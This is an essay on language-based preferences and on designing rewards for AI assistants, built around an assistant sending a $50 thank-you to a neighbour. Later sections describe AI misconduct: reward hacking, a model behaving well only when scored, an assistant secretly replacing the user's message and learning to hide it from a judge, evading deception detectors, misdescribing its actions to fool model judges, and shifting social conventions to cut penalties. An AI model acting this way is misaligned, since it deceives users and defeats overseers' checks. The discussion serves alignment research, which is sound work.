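In *Language-based Games*, Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass define a player's utility over descriptions of the game, rather than adding a norm rating to the money. They fix a language for each game, which might contain only statements about who does what, or also statements about what the players believe. A *situation* is a consistent set of statements in that language that is as complete as possible. A language-based utility function assigns a number to each situation, so a player can prefer one state of the world to another only if the language can express the difference.

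One of their games is a prisoner's dilemma between two people who hate to confirm a low opinion of themselves. The ordinary payoffs, with Alice's first, are:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Alice defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The language also includes the statement "Bob is sure that Alice will defect". If this is true and she does defect, her utility is −1 whatever Bob does. Otherwise, it is the number in the table. The same rule applies to Bob. The value of defecting for Alice therefore depends on what Bob expects her to do, even though the money payoffs stay the same.

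With this small change, the game has no *Nash equilibrium*, even if the players may choose at random. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, and both have correct beliefs about what the other will do. Suppose Alice is certain to defect and Bob knows it. Defecting would give her −1, so she would rather cooperate, which gives her at least 0. If Bob isn't sure that she will defect, the ordinary payoffs apply and she should defect for certain. But then Bob, whose beliefs must be correct, would be sure that she will defect, and she would again rather cooperate.

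The language in which people form preferences can also leave out distinctions. Bjorndahl and colleagues describe a shopper who crosses town to save $50 on a $300 suitcase but not on a $20,000 car. If her language has only the phrase "about $20,000" for every price from $20,000 to $20,500, she can't prefer the cheaper of two cars in that range, though she can prefer $19,950 to $20,000 because those prices fall under different phrases. The theorist has to decide which prices each phrase covers, and a clever enough choice could fit many kinds of odd behaviour.

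Language-based utility in this form gives each situation one value. If "she paid him" and "she sent him $50" are both true and both in the language, they belong to the same situation, and choosing one phrase over the other doesn't change its value. To explain the trade-off game, Bjorndahl and colleagues would have to say that the label changed something the player can describe, such as what the experimenter called the option, or changed the language she used to think about her choice. They suggest that a phrase's meaning may vary with context, as "cheap" means different prices for a car and a lunch, but leave a full account to future work.

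In Capraro's LENS model, Linguistic content triggers Emotions and suggests Norms, which together shape the player's Strategy. In one study, 567 Americans rated how they felt about words for actions in a dictator game. "Donate" scored 0.355 and "give" 0.325, while "take" scored −0.315 and "steal" −0.49. A standard tool that scores words by their dictionary senses gave both "give" and "take" zero. Capraro reports that scores from the language model GPT-4, which reflect context, helped explain dictators' choices beyond what the money could.

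*Behavioural economics has been missing a crucial variable* (Capraro, 2026) argues that economics is moving from outcome-based to language-based preferences, and that language models now allow economists to measure the emotional and moral content of words. Language models may make that measurement possible, but the LENS model doesn't yet include a utility function, as Capraro acknowledges, or specify what happens when emotions and norms conflict. Without these, it can be made to fit nearly any effect of wording after the fact. Krupka and Weber's formula is easier to prove wrong, because researchers can collect the ratings before the game and then check whether they predict what people choose.

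### Meanings that move

An accurate measurement of behaviour can go out of date, sometimes because someone tries to influence that behaviour. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents regularly collected their children late and a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then just under $3, for arriving ten or more minutes late. Over the next few weeks, late arrivals at those centres roughly doubled. There was no such rise at the four centres without a fine.

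In the seventeenth week the six centres withdrew the fine, but late arrivals stayed at the higher level until the study ended a few weeks later. Parents paid nothing for lateness both before the fine and after it, and lateness took up the same amount of the teacher's time, yet parents were late more often afterwards. A common interpretation is that the fine led parents to see the teacher's patience as a service rather than a favour, and that they still saw it as a service once it was free.

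Brekke, Kverndokk and Nyborg (2003) model how a fee can excuse people from contributing effort. Each person has a morally ideal level of effort, which she finds by asking what would be best if everyone did it. She loses more utility the further she falls short of it. Suppose neighbours are each asked to spend a Saturday morning cleaning the playground or pay a $30 fee. If $30 is enough to hire a cleaner for one family's share, and families value the free morning at more than $30, then it is best for everyone to pay. The ideal effort falls to zero, and nobody who pays has anything to feel guilty about. A $10 fee wouldn't have this effect, because it wouldn't cover a family's share of the cleaning.

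The model explains why paying people can reduce blood donation and volunteering, but it fits the day-care centres less well. Once the centres dropped the fine, parents should have lost their excuse and become punctual again, but they didn't. Gneezy and Rustichini offer another explanation that doesn't depend on meaning. Before the fine, parents may have worried about what the centre would do if they were often late, such as expelling the child. The small fine suggested that nothing worse would happen, and parents still believed this after the fine ended. The experiment can't be used to tell which explanation is right, and it involved only ten centres in one city. On either explanation, a reward for punctuality that ignored the centre's history would have predicted the wrong behaviour after week 17.

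People also choose wording for their own benefit. In a study that Capraro describes, recipients in a dictator game could select the wording that the dictator would read. The dictator had to either keep the whole sum or give it all away. Some recipients chose the words most likely to get them the money. An AI agent that writes its own reports could also choose words for its own benefit. If enough people exploit a word like "steal", others may stop taking it seriously, and its rating would fall.

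People are still working out what a message from an AI means to them, and labeling a message as AI-written changes how they respond to it. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak varied who wrote a reply to someone's troubles and who the reader thought had written it. AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a human had written theirs. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive than the others did. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, and it shrank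 when participants suspected that the supposed human had used AI.

This is close to the case in which the assistant replaces the parent's thank-you note with its own. A label identifying who wrote a message changes what the message is evidence of. "I feel for you" is evidence of sympathy if a friend wrote it, but readers may doubt that software has any sympathy to show. As people get used to writing with AI, they might treat a machine-written note like a printed card that someone took the trouble to choose, and the AI label could then lower ratings less. But the labels in Rubin and colleagues' studies were often false, and people were still pleased to think that a human had written to them. The ratings therefore measure the value of believing that someone cares, which the neighbour would also believe if he never found out about the substitution.

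### Whether money or outcomes are at fault

Capraro presents the effect of wording as evidence against models in which "utility depends on consequences alone". Falk and colleagues likewise describe their result as a problem for the "consequentialist practice" of judging an action by its consequences whatever the alternatives were. In both cases the models that fail are functions of money. A philosopher who writes meaning into outcomes can fit all the results by recording more:

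| What the experimenters changed | What the outcome would have to include |
|---|---|
| the player had to lie | that she lied |
| the dictator could take $1 | the options she turned down |
| the proposer could have split evenly | what the offer showed about the proposer |
| the centre introduced and then withdrew a fine | how parents had come to see lateness |
| a label attributed the reply to an AI | who the reader thought had written it |

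No experiment could defeat this strategy, though each new result may give the designer more to record about an outcome. The relabelled trade-off game is the most awkward case, because the outcome has to include the words on the screen, and Broome's rule allows this only if the words justify a preference. The player learns nothing about the division from "more fair" that she can't see from the payoffs. Unless she reasonably takes the label as evidence of what other people think is fair, it is as irrelevant as the typeface of the thank-you note, and a designer would do better to teach the assistant to ignore it than to copy the participants. Lying is different, because the difference between a lie and the truth can plainly justify a preference.

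It is harder to tell whether people avoid lying because of the lie itself or because of its effects. Gneezy's receivers never found out what they had lost, so honest senders weren't sparing them any hurt feelings. But a sender who lies may feel guilty afterwards, and that guilt is also an effect of the lie. A sender who only wants to avoid guilt should be willing to take a pill that prevents it and then lie for the extra dollar, while one who minds deceiving people would refuse the pill. Both kinds of sender are honest in Gneezy's game, so we can't tell from his data how many there were of each.

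## Writing rewards for AI agents whose actions carry meaning

A trained assistant's good behaviour is as hard to interpret as that of Gneezy's honest senders. If the assistant never sends a friend a wage note, it may be avoiding the insult or just whatever lost it points in training.

### What a reward leaves undecided

During training, a program scores the model's actions and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This process does not itself make the scoring rule the model's goal. Suppose the designer subtracts 8 points for every wage note, a program checks every note, and all the wage notes in training contain the words "for your time". An assistant could get a perfect score because it avoids treating friends as hired help, avoids that phrase, or avoids losing points. An assistant that avoids the phrase will still write "for services rendered" later, and one that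 avoids losing points will send a wage note when it can tell that the note won't be scored.

Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which a trained agent pursues a goal in new situations that its designer didn't intend. It differs from *reward hacking*, in which the reward itself gives points for behaviour the designer didn't want. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI alignment, points out that people's goals also differ from their rewards. Many of us refuse an addictive drug that our brains would find very rewarding, because we don't want to become addicts. That difference is welcome, but a designer can't count on the difference between her assistant's goals and its rewards being welcome too.

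An agent can also know a norm without acting on it. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) placed language-model agents in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and in games where players contribute to a shared fund. The agents often failed to act morally even when the researchers spelled out the moral context, particularly when doing so lowered their payoff. So a reward that detects insults perfectly may still produce an agent that recognises an insult and sends it anyway once the scoring stops.

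In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) use philosophical work on the nature of norms to ask when the behaviour of an agent trained by reinforcement learning counts as moral. A developer can start with a cruder test by observing what the agent does in situations unlike those in training, including some where it has reason to think nobody is checking.

### Five rewards for the same $50

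Developers can still make the right lesson easier or harder to learn by choosing what the reward depends on. The table lists five designs for the parent's assistant. The last column covers a case where the assistant discards the parent's message and sends another under her name, and neither she nor the neighbour finds out.

| Design | What the reward depends on | Wage note to a friend | Her words replaced |
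|---|---|---|---|
| End-result check | whether $50 arrived | full marks | full marks |
| Fixed penalty | which listed action the assistant took | penalty, if listed | penalty, if listed and logged |
| Learned reward model | whatever human raters compared | low score, if raters disliked such notes | full marks, unless raters saw her draft |
| Model judge with a rubric | the record and the written criteria | low score, if the judge recognises the insult | low score, if the record includes her draft |
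| Reward on internal states | the assistant's internal activity as well | low score, if a detector recognises the attitude | low score, if a detector recognises the deception |

The check on the money takes the least work and is the hardest to dispute. A designer might try to improve it by also checking the finished note, but she would need one of the other designs to decide whether the note treats the neighbour as hired help.

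### Penalties attached to actions

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) compared rewarding acts with rewarding consequences. They trained a small language model to play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. One reward, based on acts, subtracted 3 points whenever the model defected against a player who had cooperated on the previous move. Another, based on consequences, gave the model the total of both players' payoffs.

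Both rewards discourage betraying a cooperator, but they differ on how to treat a defector. With the payoffs from Alice and Bob's game, the total is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does. Cooperating raises the total by 1 if the other player cooperates and by 3 if the other defects. The reward for consequences therefore favours cooperating with everyone, whereas the penalty doesn't apply to how the model treats someone who has just defected. The penalty resembles an ordinary duty of gratitude, which governs how the parent treats a neighbour who has done her a favour but not how she treats one who hasn't.

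After training with the penalty, the model kept to the norm almost every time. When Tennant and colleagues moved the models to other games, the one trained on total payoffs cooperated too much. It seems to have learned to cooperate, although its reward had measured only the total. Swapping the meanings of the words that stood for the two moves also changed what the models did, which suggests that they had partly learned to respond to the labels rather than to what the moves accomplished. An assistant that had learned to avoid the button marked "services" might likewise press it if the app's makers renamed it.

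*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the other games were too similar to the training game, and the training too long, for the experiment to show how far the lesson generalises. It also objects that the rewards ignored the reasoning behind each move. Both objections are fair. Defecting is also much easier for a program to recognise than an insult in a note.

Even so, a fixed penalty has advantages over the more flexible designs. Anyone can look up what it forbids, and the assistant can't avoid it by arguing. It suits acts that a program can recognise and that are nearly always wrong, such as sending a message under someone's name without their approval. It suits wage notes less well, because their meaning depends on earlier events, such as Monday's offer of pay.

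### Rewards learned from comparisons

Instead of listing forbidden acts, a developer can show people pairs of notes, ask which is better, and fit a *reward model* that predicts their answers. Developers then train the assistant to score well on the reward model. This is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the usual assumption behind it, which is that people choose the better option more reliably the more it is better. For two notes,

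P(gift chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (U(gift) − U(wage))))

where U is the utility the model assigns to a note and β measures how reliable the raters are. If β is 1 and 80 per cent of raters choose the gift, the fitted difference is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.4 points.

The formula treats the other 20 per cent as mistaken, but they may have assumed that the neighbour minds children for a living because the developer never told the raters whether he did. Every rater would then have judged correctly for the case they had in mind, and the reward model would have averaged two cases in which the same note means different things. More raters would make the average more precise without separating the cases. To separate them, the developer would have to tell each rater about the relationship as well as show them the note.

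Combining the preferences of people who really disagree causes a different problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report a proof that fitting one reward to many people's comparisons amounts to a *Borda count*, an election in which each voter's ranking gives an option one point for every option below it. Suppose 60 raters prefer a gift of money to the child's drawing and the drawing to a wage, while 40 prefer the drawing to a wage and a wage to a gift of money. The gift earns 120 points, the drawing 140 and the wage 40, so the drawing wins although most raters ranked the gift of money first. A drawing might be a sensible compromise for a whole city, but the assistant is writing to one neighbour, who may be among the 60.

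Raters can also share a blind spot. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most raters don't notice some kinds of discrimination, a system trained on their answers will do harm. They suggest giving more weight to the answers of the people whom the harm would affect. On the street where neighbors send presents to everyone except the immigrant family, the developer would ask that family about wage notes. This is better than asking the neighbors, though the family may have grown used to such notes.

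### A model judge with written criteria

Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly give a language model written instructions and have it judge instead. In *Constitutional AI*, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles, and the developers then train it on the revisions. A later version drew its principles from members of the public. The principles are at least open to inspection, unlike the numbers inside a reward model.

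A *rubric* makes the criteria more specific by listing what a particular answer should and shouldn't do, with a weight for each item. A model judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns. A rubric for the thank-you note might give 4 points for thanking the neighbour, 2 for mentioning something about the afternoon, and 6 for not presenting the money as pay. A warm gift note earns all 12 points, for a reward of 1. "Thank you, this is for your time" earns only the 4 points for thanking the neighbour, for a reward of about 0.33.

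Scoring answers on separate criteria seems to help. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on medical and scientific questions and compared rubrics with judges that gave each answer one overall rating. Their best rubric method improved results by up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, and by up to 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. It helped smaller judges in particular.

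But the assistant is trained to satisfy the judge, and the judge makes mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how those mistakes changed during training. They trained a model with either a weak or a strong judge, and regularly checked its answers with a panel of three more capable models from different companies. At each check, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and counted how many the whole panel rejected.

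| Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training (medical, science) | Wrong credits, medical | Wrong credits, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83%, 76% | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92%, 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A weak judge agreed with the panel about four times in five, but by the end of training most of what the model was learning from it was wrong, because the model had moved towards answers the judge misjudged. On HealthBench, the model trained with this judge reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while its reward kept rising. Larger trained models showed the same pattern.

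The two judges made similar mistakes, the weak one about seven times as often. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, only implied what was required, or was merely on the right topic. For example, a judge might accept the thanks alone when the rubric asked the assistant to thank the neighbour *and* offer to return the favour. It might also accept any sentence with the child's name in it as meeting a criterion about mentioning the afternoon.

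Even with the strong judge, training with the rubric made answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while equally capable judges without one preferred the model from before training. Most criteria reward including something, so an answer can gain by including more. A thank-you note trained this way might mention the pancakes, the park, the child's drawing and three ways of returning the favour, and leave the neighbour wondering what the parent wants from him. The designer could add a criterion against gushing, but only if she recognised the problem.

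These experiments concern medicine and science, and the panel is only a stand-in for careful human readers, though it agrees with them about as well as they agree with one another. But there is little reason to expect gratitude to be easier to judge, since a wrong dose is usually easier to recognize than a coldly worded thank-you.

### More judges, and judges that commit first

Developers can try to catch one judge's errors by adding other judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that changing the judge changes the trained model even when the rubric stays the same, so the rubric alone doesn't determine what the model learns. Its method scores answers with several judges and uses their disagreement as part of the reward. This should help when the judges make different mistakes.

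Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, gives reason to doubt that a reward for agreement among judges would catch wrong answers. A model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and trained on the answers it approved. Zhou had it answer without writing out its reasoning, to keep its accuracy low. The share of answers it approved rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20 per cent. Zhou then showed the trained model's wrong answers to judges from three model families, and all three judges approved 55 per cent of them. A reward for agreement would miss wrong answers like these, which all the judges find plausible.

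Making the judge write down its own answer before using the one it was judging did work, cutting its approval rate for wrong answers from 72 per cent to about 1 per cent. A thank-you note has no single right answer, but the judge could decide what the occasion calls for, such as thanks for a favour with no hint of pay, before reading the assistant's note. Nobody has shown that this works for notes, and Zhou's explanation of why the method works depends on the two answers having to match exactly.

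### Whether model judges know what people find appropriate

A model judge that is easy to fool in training can still be good at predicting what people consider appropriate. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) compared the language model GPT-4.5's ratings of how appropriate various acts are in 555 everyday scenarios with people's average ratings. The model's ratings accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the averages, and predicted them better than individual people usually did. On this evidence, a model judge could do much of the rating that Krupka and Weber had people do, at a fraction of the cost.

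An average can be a poor guide to a particular neighbourhood, though. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) asked four models how people in different societies would rate acts such as arguing at a party, and found that the models made the societies look more alike than they are. A judge with this fault would work well for people who follow the majority's customs but fail a visitor who doesn't shake hands, or a neighbour who always finds money between friends insulting.

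People may also apply different norms to software. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) had people rate ways of dividing money in a dictator game, where the dictator was either a person or a language model acting for a person. Raters considered the same division most appropriate for both, but they judged the model's divisions more harshly. For divisions that gave away 40% of the money or less, a randomly chosen rating of the model was lower than a randomly chosen rating of a person 16 percentage points more often than it was higher. For generous divisions, the difference was about 5 points. A rubric copied from human etiquette may therefore be too lenient on an assistant. For example, readers may excuse a curt note from the parent because they assume she was rushed, but see indifference in the same note from her assistant because software doesn't need to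 rush.

High agreement with people is also weak evidence that a judge will stay accurate when used as a reward. The comparison with average ratings used scenarios that nobody had designed to mislead the model. Training produces notes that score well with this particular judge, and the judge is most likely to disagree with people on those notes.

### Rewards that depend on what happens inside the agent

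A fixed penalty, a reward model and a rubric all score what an outside observer could find out. Byrnes calls such rewards *behaviorist* and argues that they will eventually teach capable agents to hide misconduct, because in practice a penalty for lying applies only when the agent is caught.

Suppose the assistant saves 1 point of effort each time it replaces the parent's message. The judge discovers one replacement in 50 and subtracts 100 points for it, so the assistant loses an average of 2 points in penalties per replacement and does better by leaving her words alone. But if it learned to make replacements that the judge discovers only once in 500 tries, the average penalty would fall to 0.2 points, and each replacement would gain it 0.8 points. The designer can raise the penalty tenfold, but the assistant can respond by getting better at hiding its replacements.

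People don't always learn this lesson, and Byrnes tries to explain why. He argues that the reward signals in our brains depend partly on what we are thinking. For example, we feel bad when we realise that we have hurt an absent friend, even though nobody saw us do it. He calls the pleasure of being well thought of *Approval Reward*, and says we also get it by imagining what people we admire would think of us. It leads us to follow norms when we are alone, and to be proud of doing so.

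He suggests that this lasts because the brain learns to recognise other people's feelings when they are present, then keeps using that ability when they are absent, without unlearning it. For a similar reason, we stay afraid of a spider after we close our eyes. An ordinary learning agent that was penalised only while the spider was visible would soon learn to close its eyes to avoid the penalty.

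A designer could try to imitate this by collecting cases in which she knows the assistant deceived someone. She would train a detector to recognise the internal activity that accompanies deception, and subtract points whenever the detector responds. The assistant would lose points for the undiscovered substitution at once, even though it has the same effects as an honest delivery. A detector for contempt could in principle distinguish a wage note that the assistant wrote as a slight from one it wrote by mistake, even though nothing in the text would reveal the difference. The deception detector would also supply the honesty ratings that Grietzer's two-part utility requires.

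However, training against a detector also rewards any internal change that stops the detector from responding. The assistant might stop deceiving people, or it might keep deceiving them with a pattern of activity the detector doesn't recognise. Byrnes doesn't claim to have solved this. He strongly doubts that Approval Reward would work in a very capable AI, and he offers human social feelings as evidence that better kinds of reward exist but doesn't have a design for one. He also expects today's language models to be less prone to the problem than future systems, because much of their ability comes from imitating people.

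Humans are an imperfect model. Our wish for approval depends on whose approval we want. A child on the street that pays the immigrant family might feel proud of writing the wage note, and a reward that perfectly reproduced this feeling would also reproduce the contempt.

Developers can look inside a model to monitor its training, which is a more modest use than setting a reward. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the probability that their trained model gave to certain answers with and without the rubric. As the model absorbed the rubric, the gap between the two narrowed. In every run this measure tracked the panel's scores closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and with the weak judge it stopped improving at around the point where training stopped helping. It gave a much better warning than the training reward, which rose to the end. However, the measure doesn't reveal a model's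 motives, and it would probably become less reliable if developers started rewarding models for it.

### Whose description the judge uses

To judge what an action means, a judge needs to know what the assistant did, and the easiest source is usually the assistant's own account. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that changing only an agent's account of its actions can raise the rate at which model judges approve failed tasks by up to 90 per cent. The assistant that called its wage note "a frank acknowledgement of his time" would therefore have a fair chance of being believed.

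The designer can ignore the assistant's account and give the judge the note, the parent's draft and the record of the transfer. The judge can't work out from these what "for your time" conveys on this street, so it also needs a description of local conventions. The designer can freeze that description when training starts or update it as usage changes.

A frozen description goes out of date. If people on the street start writing "for your time" on presents as a pleasantry, the judge will keep penalising it, and if "a small thank-you" becomes a sarcastic insult, the judge will keep rewarding it. On the usual reading of the Haifa fine, the meaning of lateness changed within a few weeks. A frozen rubric can also become inadequate during training even when the street stays the same, because the model produces behaviour that nobody anticipated when writing the criteria.

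A description that follows current usage avoids this but gives the assistant an incentive to change that usage. Suppose the judge subtracts 8 points multiplied by the share of people who take "for your time" as a wage, and using the phrase saves trouble worth 5 points. While that share is 90 per cent, the penalty is 7.2 points and the assistant loses 2.2 points each time it uses the phrase. If the share fell to 50 per cent, the penalty would be 4 points and the assistant would gain 1. Suppose also that the share would fall that far once people had got used to the phrase from 10,000 notes. The assistant would lose at most 22,000 points on those notes and recover them over the next 22,000, which a popular assistant might send in a day. With a frozen judge, it would keep losing 2.2 points on every note.

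Developers often train models on short, separate tasks, which gives a model no incentive to run a campaign to change conventions. But conventions can drift in the same way without a plan. If each new judge learns the conventions from recent messages, and assistants wrote many of those messages, the habits of one generation of assistants become the standard for the next.

If the phrase really has become friendly, and it offended only because of what it represented, in Jonker's sense, the neighbour has nothing left to complain about. But something is still wrong if manners changed because the change suited the party whose manners were being scored, much as something would be wrong if a restaurant could gradually alter its customers' sense of taste.

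Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the same problem for preferences. A system that satisfies whatever people currently prefer may shift or manipulate those preferences. To prevent this, we would have to say which changes in people's values are legitimate, and they don't think it is obvious how to do that.

A designer can ease the dilemma by keeping the review procedure fixed while letting the description of the conventions change. People could review the conventions at set intervals, excluding messages written by assistants from the evidence and asking those who receive the notes as well as those who send them. Between reviews, the judge could apply a new reading immediately when people start to find a phrase insulting, but wait for the next review when they stop minding one, since the assistant stands to gain from that change. Waiting would make some messages stiffer than they need to be,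 which seems tolerable. But the reviewers will have been receiving messages from assistants for years, so no review is wholly independent of the assistants' influence.

If a neighbour says he would now rather have a wage, he shouldn't have to wait for a review. The assistant can take his word for how to treat him, as long as it didn't talk him into saying so.

### Norms for a social role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers should stop treating anyone's preferences as the final target. They propose that an AI system should follow norms appropriate to its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those norms. A general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume that it knows what someone wants, or that her preferences in one situation carry over to another. It helps her make hard choices without pretending that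 one option is best. It respects her values, which may differ from her immediate request, and lets them change without steering them. It also takes other people into account.

This fits the $50 example better than matching the parent's preferences would. If she says only "thank him" and a good assistant doesn't know whether the afternoon was a favour, it will ask. It will let her choose between the dinner and the drawing, and it won't replace her message, even with one she would have liked better. On these points the proposal matches Grietzer's account of support practices, although the proposal starts from what people could agree to rather than from what makes a friendship flourish.

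The proposal rests on the claim that concepts such as gratitude and helpfulness both describe an act and evaluate it. To decide whether an act was helpful, we have to work out what someone was trying to do and whether the act advanced it. A reward function that includes "helpfulness" as another measured feature hides this reasoning. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling human decisions in stages. A person first evaluates the options under each concept separately, then weighs the results against each other where she can, and finally decides. If she can't weigh them, the model leaves the options unranked.

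The proposal's defenders say that common training methods already teach role norms, since raters usually answer questions like "Which reply is more helpful?" and not "Which do you want?" If so, the proposal would mainly change how developers combine the answers. In one of the paper's examples, most users would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but the copyright holders might still have a veto. A neighbour could have a similar veto over messages that treat him as hired help, no matter how many raters thought the wage note was fine.

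A developer who has agreed on the norms for a good assistant still needs raters, a reward model or a judge to train a model to follow them. Mahmoud's and Zhou's results apply to a judge of good assistance as much as to any other judge. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that language models still struggle with subtle questions about what one ought to do. They suggest supporting the models with formal systems for reasoning about duties and arguments, but admit that combining these systems with machine learning needs much more work.

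The negotiation is the hardest part to defend. Many roles have had bad norms. A good servant was once expected not to speak unless spoken to, and most households would have agreed with that. On the street with the immigrant family, the majority benefits from the custom. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues know that social norms can be oppressive, and instead of counting votes they favour agreements that nobody could reasonably reject. But to say whose objection is reasonable, the negotiators must already have some idea of what people owe each other, which is where Anderson would have told them to start. Even a thank-you note involves at least two people, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that it is much less clear what it means to assist several people with conflicting values than to assist one.

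### When checking the result is enough

These difficulties don't arise if the parent only wants $50 moved between her own accounts. The transfer expresses nothing to anybody, and checking that the right sum reached the right account covers everything she cares about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single numerical reward for narrow tasks like this, where people are willing to trade one consideration against another. Their examples are buying groceries, planning a trip and solving mathematics homework.

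Checking the end result, where possible, can be much safer than using a judge. In Zhou's experiment, a model trained on whether its answers matched the solutions became slightly more accurate, and the gap between the share of answers the judge approved and the share that were correct didn't grow. The danger of using a judge also depends on how often the model is wrong. The gap can't exceed the share of incorrect answers, because those are the only ones the judge can approve by mistake. When the model answered without reasoning and got 21 per cent right, the limit was 79 points and the gap reached about 74. When it could reason step by step and got 84 per cent right, the limit was 16 points and the gap was about 9.

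A reward for the end result is enough only if the check covers everything that matters about the result, the assistant can't tamper with the check, and how the assistant got there doesn't matter. Homework often fails the last condition, because a teacher wants to know whether the pupil understood. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematical reasoning that a check on the final answer would miss. The transfer to the neighbour also fails this condition if the assistant could raise the money by selling the parent's bicycle.

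Many tasks have parts that a designer can reward differently. The same survey reports that training with both exact checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone. For the $50, a program can check the amount and the recipient, a fixed penalty can apply to sending anything under the parent's name that she hasn't approved, and a judge can suggest changes to the wording. The parent can then read the note before it goes, which takes her half a minute. This is the only one of these arrangements in which the neighbour gets thanks that the parent has actually given.
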